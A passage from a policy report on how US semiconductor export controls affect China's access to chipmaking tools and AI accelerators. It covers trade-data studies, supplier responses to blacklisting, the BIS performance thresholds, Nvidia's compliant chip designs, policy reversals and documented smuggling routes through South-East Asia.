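Taiwan is the only exporter outside the United States whose sales clearly fell in both categories. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry. TSMC depends on American customers as well as American equipment, so it has strong reasons to follow US rules. European and Japanese toolmakers had more freedom until their own governments acted in 2023.

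Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have reduced US chip sales by as much as the policy did, which looks modest given its large aims. They divide the percentage fall in exports by 5, a standard estimate of how strongly buyers react to price. The result is an average over everything in the affected customs codes, and most of those chips remained legal to sell. When an accelerator needs a licence and the seller cannot get one, the control works as a ban.

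### How much of the rise did the controls cause?

The 66 percent figure depends on the hard-to-check assumption that Chinese demand for controlled tools would otherwise have moved in line with demand for uncontrolled ones. But Beijing was paying chipmakers to build the kind of factory that needs controlled tools. Bonnet and colleagues found no sign that sales of the two groups were diverging before the rules took effect, which is reassuring, but that test would miss a wave of factory building that happened to begin in 2023. They could not subtract Chinese demand for each product, because the US rules apply to a given product at the same time for every exporter. When they instead subtracted demand for each broader group of products, the estimate dropped to about 37 percent, which is still a large increase and seems a safer figure to use.

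The timing also suggests that fear of future rules mattered as much as the rules in force. Equipment exports from other countries rose by 28 percent after the October 2022 round and by 74 percent after the November 2023 round. The increase became substantial only after about eight months, which fits the rush to buy before the Dutch and Japanese controls took full effect. Some of the extra sales were therefore probably purchases that Chinese chipmakers would otherwise have made later. The data end in August 2024, too early to show whether sales then slumped.

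Even so, total Chinese equipment imports did not fall. In December 2023 they were nearly double their level a year earlier. It is unclear how much of that increase the controls caused, but they did not leave Chinese factories short of machines in general. Total imports don't show shortages of particular kinds of machines, above all EUV machines.

Only part of this trade is leakage, because the United States did not restrict legacy chip production. Legacy and advanced plants often use the same tools, and customs data record only a machine's value and product code, so they don't show which kind of plant received it.

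### Conflicting estimates

Kazunobu Hayakawa, a trade economist at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, reached different conclusions about several countries in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024), using monthly data from January 2018 to September 2023. He found that US exports of both processors and chipmaking equipment to China fell after October 2022. Dutch equipment exports fell in quantity after the US blacklisted SMIC and in price after October 2022. Japanese equipment exports did not change significantly.

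The two results for American equipment can both be right. Hayakawa's equation for US exports subtracts China's total demand for each product in each month, so it measures how American sellers did relative to their competitors. If American sales stay level while European and Japanese sales surge, Bonnet and colleagues will find no change and Hayakawa will find a fall.

The Dutch results differ mostly because the studies cover different periods. Hayakawa observes that Dutch equipment exports to China shot up from May 2023, so his data include only five months of the surge. Bonnet and colleagues have almost another year. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024), from the Korean government research institute KIEP, also finds an increase in Dutch sales, but it estimates that China's equipment imports fell by 32.5 percent overall, with the sharpest drops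 in regions that have advanced plants and foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Those companies had reason to put off expanding in China just as Chinese chipmakers were buying all the equipment they could, which may explain part of the gap between the estimates.

The Korean evidence on chips is the hardest to interpret. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) reports a significant fall in exports after October 2022, especially in memory and in simple components such as diodes and transistors. Hayakawa also found a fall in Korean memory exports but links it to the 2020 changes to the foreign direct product rule. Bonnet and colleagues found no clear change. Memory prices collapsed worldwide in 2022, and Kim and Cho found that unit prices dropped, so a fall in the value of Korean exports is weak evidence that China received fewer chips.

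### Why the trade data miss AI accelerators

Customs codes are too broad to show whether Japan's own export controls reduced sales of the restricted machines. On 23 July 2023, Japan began requiring individual licences for 22 types of chipmaking equipment and one type of inspection equipment. All 22 share a single code in Japan's trade statistics with many unrestricted machines. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, found that exports to China in that code rose after Japan announced the controls and again after it began to enforce them. They don't conclude that the controls failed. Sales of the restricted machines may well have dropped while sales of the others rose by more. Chinese import statistics divide the same equipment into ten codes, but even those are too broad to isolate the restricted items.

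AI accelerators are at least as hard to identify in trade data. The customs code for "processors and controllers" covers both an Nvidia H100, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the cheap controller in a microwave oven. The list that Bonnet and colleagues use for finished products includes solar cells and electrical switches but has no code for servers or assembled circuit boards, although many accelerators cross borders inside one or the other. Most Nvidia accelerators also ship from Taiwan, so a chip that goes from there to a server plant in Malaysia and then to Shenzhen never appears in US export figures. The 21.6 percent fall is an estimate for American chip exports in general, so it doesn't show how many accelerators China lost.

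Bonnet and colleagues looked for signs that goods were reaching China through South-East Asia. If traders were sending American chips to China by way of Singapore or Vietnam, US chip exports to the region should have risen after the controls. The researchers found no significant change, either for the ten ASEAN countries together or for Singapore alone. However, equipment exports from the other suppliers to ASEAN countries rose by between 21 and 36 percent, depending on the comparison, roughly half the effect they found for China. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia and its neighbours were building their own chip plants in these years, and Bonnet and colleagues warn against reading the increase as proof of violations. They did not trace what the ASEAN countries then sold to China.

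The ASEAN test would miss most AI chip smuggling. A smuggler who declares a server as ordinary computer equipment puts it under a code outside the 32. Bonnet and colleagues also count Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, so they cannot detect chips moving from a Hong Kong trader to a mainland laboratory. And even a ring smuggling $100 million of servers, which is large for a criminal case, would be tiny in a trade worth many billions of dollars a month. Their finding is good evidence that ordinary American chips were not rerouted through South-East Asia on a massive scale, but it provides almost no evidence about accelerators.

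### How suppliers reacted to the blacklist

The Entity List is easier to study because researchers can identify the suppliers that lost a customer. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, matches all 732 Chinese companies and institutions on three BIS lists with a commercial database of which firms supply which. It compares each American supplier that lost a customer with firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, from three years before a listing to three years after.

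The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the law required, but they also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not listed. They ended between 50 and 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than the comparison firms did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest they withdrew because an exporter may be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed company, and because a supplier that has lost one Chinese buyer to a listing may expect to lose others.

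American suppliers denied Chinese companies more than the rules required, which could have reduced leakage, since some of the customers they dropped may have been the kind of intermediary that resells to Huawei. But this caution also cost the suppliers money. Within about 20 trading days of a listing, a supplier's shares had fallen by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 of them. Revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent, banks charged the suppliers more for loans, and investment did not change significantly.

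Crosignani and colleagues calculated the $130 billion by multiplying the average loss by the number of suppliers, so the total is as uncertain as the average. Over a shorter period around the announcement, the 95 percent range for the fall in share prices runs from 1.5 to 3.8 percent. The total also measures lost market value, which reflects what investors expected in the days after each listing, not money the companies actually lost. The share-price data end in 2022, before the AI boom made several American chip companies far more valuable. The lists also cover many industries besides chips.

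The same study is the best evidence that the business did not return to the United States. In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and none in Europe or among Asian allies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. American customers became a larger share of the total only because the suppliers had lost Chinese customers, so the increase is not a sign of reshoring.

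Replacement was faster on the Chinese side. Listed companies lost American suppliers and signed up Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing foreign suppliers also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. This fits what Bonnet and colleagues found in the equipment trade, although the two teams used entirely different data.

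### Japanese exporters after Huawei's listing

Japan is a useful comparison because its companies sold Huawei many phone parts but few of the chips that Washington was trying to block. In *Supply Chain Decoupling*, Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024) found no clear sign that whole sectors of East Asian trade were separating, but they did find effects in narrow groups of products. According to Bonnet and colleagues' summary of the results, Japanese exports of high-end semiconductors to China fell significantly after Huawei's listing.

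Hayakawa describes related work on SMIC in which the same three economists found that Japanese exports of chipmaking inputs to China rose after the company was listed in December 2020, contrary to their expectations. A listing that makes American goods harder to get gives a buyer reason to order more from other countries, and SMIC's listing was mild and did not affect most Japanese goods.

*The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) uses Japan's customs declarations, which, unlike product codes, show which Chinese company each Japanese exporter was selling to. When the United States blacklisted a Chinese buyer, Japanese exports to that buyer fell significantly. The affected exporters then sold more to companies in US-aligned countries and to Chinese companies that were not on the blacklist.

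American suppliers, by contrast, dropped their unlisted Chinese customers. Legal risk may explain the difference, since much of what a Japanese manufacturer makes falls outside US jurisdiction. The extra Japanese sales may have gone to Huawei's competitors, which were taking its customers in those years. Some may have gone to firms buying on behalf of a listed company. Jinji and colleagues measured who received the goods, not who finally used them, so their result fits either explanation.

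The Japanese suppliers also recovered better than the American ones. In *The ripple beyond borders*, Hayakawa and Ito compared 17 major Japanese suppliers to Huawei with similar companies from 2016 to 2021. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020, but most had made up the loss by 2021. Those that did a lot of research and development had not, probably because they had customised their parts for Huawei and needed time to adapt them for other customers. Total sales held steady or rose. *The collateral damage of US export control regulations on Japanese suppliers' exports*, also by Hayakawa and Ito, finds that the suppliers sold more at home and to other Asian economies. These estimates deserve less weight than the American ones because they cover only 17 companies, but they suggest that a firm can replace a blacklisted customer fairly easily if its products are standard and its government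 has not joined the restrictions.

### Deflection under sanctions

Studies of the sanctions on Iran around 2010 and on Russia from 2014 also found that trade moved to other partners, which reduced the harm to the sanctioned country. Bonnet and colleagues relate their own results to this research. The comparison is limited because sanctions often aim to shrink a whole economy and also block payments, travel and the target's own exports. Exports are also easier to reroute, since a country can find new buyers for its oil or carpets more easily than a new seller of EUV machines.

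The restrictions on Russia after 2022 were closer to a coordinated cut-off. Using the same method, Bonnet and colleagues estimate that chip exports to Russia from the six non-US suppliers fell by about 93 percent and that equipment exports nearly vanished. They caution that they cannot separate the effect of the US chip rules from that of the sanctions Western governments imposed after the invasion of Ukraine. In China's case, by contrast, equipment sales soared while most allied governments were still deciding whether to act. The Russian figures exclude goods that arrived through intermediaries in other countries.

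Controls on Russia also hurt American firms. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses the US restrictions of 2014 as a natural experiment. American firms became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia, but their other exports and average pay fell too. The share of US exports subject to some control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so such effects now reach more companies.

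### Building chip factories in the United States

Blacklisting takes customers away from American companies without giving them any reason to build factories at home. South Korea's experience suggests that the controlled country may have a stronger reason to build them. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. *The impact of export controls on international trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) found that Korean buyers turned to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Production inside South Korea increased afterwards, partly because Japanese companies made more there.

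The United States has used subsidies instead. Crosignani and colleagues cite $280 billion for the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, but most of that is for general scientific research. Congress gave the chip industry about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories.

For ten years, a company that accepts the money may not expand the capacity of an advanced chip plant in China by more than 5 percent, or of an existing plant that makes older chips by more than 10 percent. These conditions matter to Samsung and SK Hynix, which took American subsidies and own large memory plants in China. They close off one possible leak, in which subsidised companies build up Chinese capacity themselves. They do not apply to SMIC or Huawei, which took no subsidies, and they do not stop toolmakers from selling machines to Chinese customers.

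TSMC's plants in Phoenix, Arizona, are the most important result so far for AI chips. TSMC announced the project on 15 May 2020, the same day BIS announced the rule that would cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. The Commerce Department later awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, and in March 2025 the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. The first plant began volume production on a 4-nanometre process in late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first wafer made there for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia accelerators that followed the H100 and H200. In January 2026 TSMC said a second plant would start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC's newest processes remain in Taiwan.

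Turning a finished wafer into accelerators requires cutting it into dies and mounting them beside HBM on a base with extremely fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does this for Nvidia mainly in Taiwan, so the Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on a plant near Phoenix in October 2025 and expects to begin production in 2028. TSMC was still applying in January 2026 for permits to build its own packaging plant in Arizona. Until such plants open, an interruption in Taiwan would stop the supply of accelerators even if every die came from the United States. Most of the memory would still have to come from South Korea.

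Tariffs are the other tool for bringing production home, but the first US tariff on AI chips does little to achieve this. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, among them Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI308. He exempted imports for American data centres, so the largest American buyers have no new reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. Chips licensed for sale to China pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so the duty mostly lets the government collect a share of those sales.

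Reshoring protects the American supply of chips if war, blockade or an earthquake closes factories in Taiwan, and that may justify its cost. But it has little effect on what China obtains. A distributor in Malaysia can divert an accelerator with an Arizona die as easily as one with a Taiwanese die, and a Chinese company can rent either over a network. Domestic manufacturing does simplify the law a little, because US export rules apply to American-made goods wherever they are, without relying on the foreign direct product rule. It might also have made Huawei's use of a front company riskier, because American investigators can inspect a factory in Phoenix without asking another government.

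The stronger link between the two policies is suppliers' revenue. Crosignani and colleagues argue that the US government should create demand at home for the products it forbids companies to sell to China. Each new American chip plant needs etching, deposition and inspection machines, often from American toolmakers, and those orders could replace some of the Chinese sales that the toolmakers may lose as controls tighten. However, new plants take years to build, and a supplier can lose a Chinese customer as soon as that customer is blacklisted.

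## How do the controls on AI accelerators differ from the earlier blacklisting?

When BIS blacklisted Huawei, suppliers had to check who their customers were, whereas the limit it set for AI accelerators in October 2022 depends on what a chip can do and applies to every customer in China. Nvidia has twice designed chips to fall just below the limit, and the US government has repeatedly changed what China may buy since January 2025. Accelerators also differ from the phone chips, foundry services and chipmaking tools in the earlier cases, mostly in ways that make them more likely to leak.

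### The performance limit

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running AI models consists mostly of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the speed listed on the data sheet.

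Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed for a different kind of arithmetic. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800 either way. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest. BIS also ignores the faster speeds that many data sheets advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. For the H100, that advertised speed is 3,958 trillion operations a second, twice the figure BIS counts.

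The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. It prevents designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. For example, four 400 mm² chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would together match an H100. Each would be below a TPP limit of 4,800, but its performance density of 10 would still bring it under the controls. Only silicon with newer, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so adding a large piece of cheap, older silicon doesn't lower the density.

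A chip falls under the control if it meets any row of this table.

| Band | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip in the upper band needs a licence for China. Sellers can export one in the lower band there without a licence if they notify BIS first and BIS does not object. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt if they score below 4,800. BIS introduced these figures in October 2023 and has kept them since, although it has changed what foundries must prove about the chips they make.

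The next table applies the formulas to five Nvidia chips. The A800's die measures 826 mm² and the others' 814 mm².

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The H20 is the only one outside both bands.

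### Chips built to pass beneath it

The original rule of October 2022 had a different second test. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, but the A800, with its slower link, met only the first.

Nvidia then did the same with the H100, cutting its link from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to make the H800. The H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the chip was still legal. A slow link hampers training when thousands of chips work on one model, because they must constantly exchange results, but good programmers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using communication software its engineers had written for the purpose.

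The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test with the current thresholds, which took effect on 17 November 2023. From then on, both the A800 and the H800 needed licences.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the level at which the lower band begins for a chip of its performance density. Nvidia had little room to go higher. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 avoids the lower band only if its density is below 1.6, which would require about 3,000 mm² of advanced silicon, nearly four times the area of an H100.

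The October 2023 rule therefore limited arithmetic performance. Matching 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s, plus the extra servers, power and networking. But the thresholds do not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled HBM sold by itself, but not HBM packaged with a processor. Each H20 sold to China after that date contained memory that a supplier would have needed a licence to ship separately.

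ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese purchases of the three Nvidia chips, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | after October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

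Together, the chips designed around the rules come to about 378,000 H100e. That is about four-fifths of all legal Chinese purchases of foreign accelerators, which ChinaTalk puts at just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the rest are A100s that Nvidia sold before the controls began. These estimates are firmer than any for smuggling because Nvidia reports its revenue publicly. One smaller entry looks wrong because it counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308X chips as 21,500 H100e, which would give each a TPP above 10,000, far too high for a chip that AMD designed to be legal.

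The H20s' total computing power depends heavily on how it is measured. By memory speed, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, which is eight times the figure by arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed matters more for training and for processing prompts, while memory speed matters more for generating answers. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. This gap in the rule has become more serious since 2023 because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

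### Three reversals

The Biden administration tried to limit leakage through third countries with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy accelerators almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. Most countries, including India and Malaysia, were in the middle group. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders and the data centres of approved operators were exempt from this cap. A smuggler in Malaysia would then have had to compete with local buyers for a limited supply.

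The rule never had that effect. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted remote access.

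The government reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The published thresholds stayed the same, so a chip could now comply with them and still need a licence. By August BIS was approving sales again in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. ChinaTalk dates the end of H20 sales to April, so the 1.5 million chips in its estimate arrived before the ban.

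On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, this time for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800, and the MI325X about 20,900 and 6,000. BIS set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an existing limit. To qualify, a chip must also have been available in the United States when the rule appeared, which prevents manufacturers from designing a new one for China with a TPP just below 21,000.

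Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US order for advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. The 50 percent cap applies to each product's combined TPP since it first went on sale, so the volume allowed to China rises as American data centres buy more.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment. The chips may not go to military users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places whom the buyer intends to serve. A cloud company using the chips needs BIS's approval to pass models trained on them to users not named in the application. BIS can check the number and type of chips before export, but it is much harder to check what happens in a Chinese data centre, where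 officials depend largely on what the buyer tells them.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first to qualify. The presumption also remains for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would presumably refuse it the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

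Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau statement. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology", he said, arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change could narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios fit a comparison of Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000 on 4-bit arithmetic, with the H20 for the first figure and the H200 for the second. The remaining gap is smaller on the 8-bit arithmetic behind the H100e, since the similar B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

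These figures describe China's potential purchases rather than actual deliveries. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the policy to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, though one application can cover many chips. Beijing's refusal of H200s has been a further obstacle.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Outside China, exporters and officials still have to work out who is behind a buyer. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is. BIS wrote a comparable rule for affiliates of companies on the Entity List but has suspended it.

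On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement still applied, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for upper-band chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of its new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing that scheme in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed with it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. The confusion concerned only the most powerful chips, because lower-band chips had stayed in the old section.

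Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some in the administration privately believed their own policy had left a gap. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had begun circulating in Washington two days before the guidance, alleging that Chinese companies could now obtain the best AI chips without restriction. BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement continuously since 2023.

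The January 2026 rule on the H200 supports BIS's position. In it, four months before the memo was published, BIS said it was keeping a presumption of denial for companies with Chinese parents, including those located outside China. But a presumption of denial governs how officials treat an application and does not by itself oblige anyone to apply. BIS probably has the better legal argument. Still, if exporters believed they needed no licence, and BIS let them believe it for a year, chips could leak just as they would if none were required.

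Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the number is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a single source, quoted by the *South China Morning Post*, who guessed that Chinese companies had bought hundreds of thousands through foreign subsidiaries. Under the guidance, BIS allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep running and servicing their hardware until further notice, but exporters who had shipped without a licence could still face penalties.

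### Why accelerators leak differently

The table compares accelerators with the goods and services that BIS withheld from Huawei and SMIC. The last column gives the effect on leakage relative to those earlier controls. The values per kilogram are rough calculations from typical prices and weights.

| Feature | Earlier controls | AI accelerators | Leakage of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers to police | Huawei, about 150 affiliates and a limited number of chip plants | Every buyer in China and every Chinese-owned company abroad | More |
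| Value per kilogram | EUV machines: $550–1,100; phone chips: over $30,000 | Over $20,000 for a chip on a card | More than tools, similar to phone chips |
| Resale market | Almost none for Huawei's own designs or foundry orders; limited for tools | Large, because any AI developer can use a standard chip | More |
| Service from the maker | Essential for tools and foundry work, not for phone chips | Helpful for large clusters, less so for single servers | More than tools and foundry work, similar to phone chips |
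| Remote use | Only by ordering from a foundry, which must then ship the chips | Possible over a network | More |
| Number of suppliers | Several toolmakers in three countries | Mainly Nvidia, then AMD | Less |
| Obsolescence | Slow for tools, fast for phone chips | Fast | Less lasting than tools, similar to phone chips |

The largest difference for enforcement is the number of buyers. A plant that can make 7-nanometre chips takes years to build, and suppliers know where it is, whereas a server with eight accelerators will run in any room with enough power and cooling. Investigators therefore have to check thousands of possible customers and resellers in other countries.

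AI accelerators are valuable enough per kilogram to be worth shipping by air and in small consignments. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs little more than a kilogram and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even an eight-chip server, which weighs about 130 kilograms, contains accelerators worth nearly $2,000 per kilogram of the server's weight. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in dozens of containers, so it is far too large to smuggle in luggage.

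Accelerators are much easier to divert than anything custom-made for Huawei. Phone chips are just as easy to carry, but the processors that BIS withheld from Huawei were Huawei's own designs, so no trader had any in stock and Huawei needed a foundry to make more. A custom design is also easier to trace, which is how TSMC could link the Ascend die to Sophgo's order. An H100 that reaches China illegally differs from those in lawful data centres only in its serial number, and many buyers want one.

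Withholding the maker's support is a weaker safeguard for AI chips than it was for chipmaking tools, which need regular spare parts and visits from trained engineers. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, but that no one knows how well other engineers could repair it. A small laboratory can replace a failed card with another from the trader who sold it. Losing support matters more to a company training on thousands of chips, where hardware faults are routine and each can interrupt the whole job.

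Remote use of AI accelerators has a fairly close precedent in the Huawei case. When TSMC made chips for Huawei, Huawei was in effect using EUV machines that it could not import. BIS ended that arrangement in 2020 by requiring foundries to get a licence, which was possible partly because the finished chips had to cross a border. A company that rents accelerators remotely receives only data, which does not go through customs.

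The AI chip controls' main advantage over the earlier ones is the small number of suppliers. When American toolmakers limited their sales to China, European and Japanese competitors sold it more equipment, and Washington needed years of diplomacy to restrain them. No allied company sells an accelerator that could replace Nvidia's or AMD's in large numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that even within the United States, AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead without seriously threatening its dominance. China therefore has to obtain American designs indirectly or make its own. Having few suppliers helps less once finished servers leave the factory.

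AI chips become obsolete quickly, which limits the damage from each one that leaks. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip has less than a quarter of the speed of the best new one after three years, and less than a tenth after five. It still does the same amount of work, but its owner falls behind competitors who can upgrade. By contrast, the ion implanters that Applied Materials shipped to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 can help make new chips for many years.

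A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Nvidia's best chip reached about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold in 2022 and nearly 12 times in 2025, although part of that increase comes from counting 4-bit arithmetic. Each new generation therefore increases the sales Nvidia loses by obeying the limit and gives the company more reason to ask the government to relax it.

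## How do restricted chips reach China through third countries, and how many?

In most documented smuggling of AI accelerators into China, a company in South-East Asia buys servers that US rules allow it to buy, then sends them on to China. Court records describe this route in some detail but give only a rough idea of how many chips are smuggled this way. The main estimates through 2025 allow for about 200,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

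### The route

Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, and often distributors, before they reach a data centre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called this supply chain "very complicated" in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Each company checks its own customer, and Nvidia may never deal with the firm that runs the server.

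Smugglers add a false buyer to this chain, usually a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though some have had American addresses. The buyer states that the servers are for use outside China. When the servers arrive, brokers send them to mainland China, sometimes through Hong Kong. Resellers on the mainland supply AI companies, universities and data centres.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers two kinds of false buyer most likely. The first is a shell company that buys fairly small lots from resellers in various countries. The second is a working cloud company, which can order in bulk from a server maker or Nvidia, keep some of the chips and re-export the rest. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data centre to show visitors and a plausible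 reason to buy thousands of chips.

Reselling restricted chips in China can bring large profits. Resale prices there can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and in one case servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the last stage of the trade is fairly open. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips.

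### Why ordinary checks miss it

Exporters need a licence, and so an official review, to ship an H100 directly to China. For most of the period since 2022, they could ship one to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without either, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent company. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution in which the papers for shipments to those two countries appeared valid when the goods left the United States. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

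When no one applies for a licence, the main safeguard is the seller's own screening, which relies heavily on documents the buyer provides. Screening stops some orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using supposed customers in Thailand as cover for Chinese ones. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. But smugglers can try another supplier when an order fails, and suppliers lose sales if they refuse honest customers by mistake.

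Physical inspections have failed too, though they should be more reliable than paperwork. One order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia required its staff to visit the customer and check that the equipment was installed properly. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as diverted. A visit only shows where servers are that day, and the owner can move them afterward. US prosecutors also allege that smugglers have shown inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China.

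Customs codes are too broad to distinguish accelerators from other goods, and customs statistics are even less useful when smugglers misdescribe shipments. CNAS notes reports of sellers relabelling them as tea or toys.

### The Supermicro indictment

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Supermicro of California. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of the company's founders, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang from its Taiwan office and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say that, starting around October 2023, the three arranged for a company in South-East Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, most of which it passed to China through brokers.

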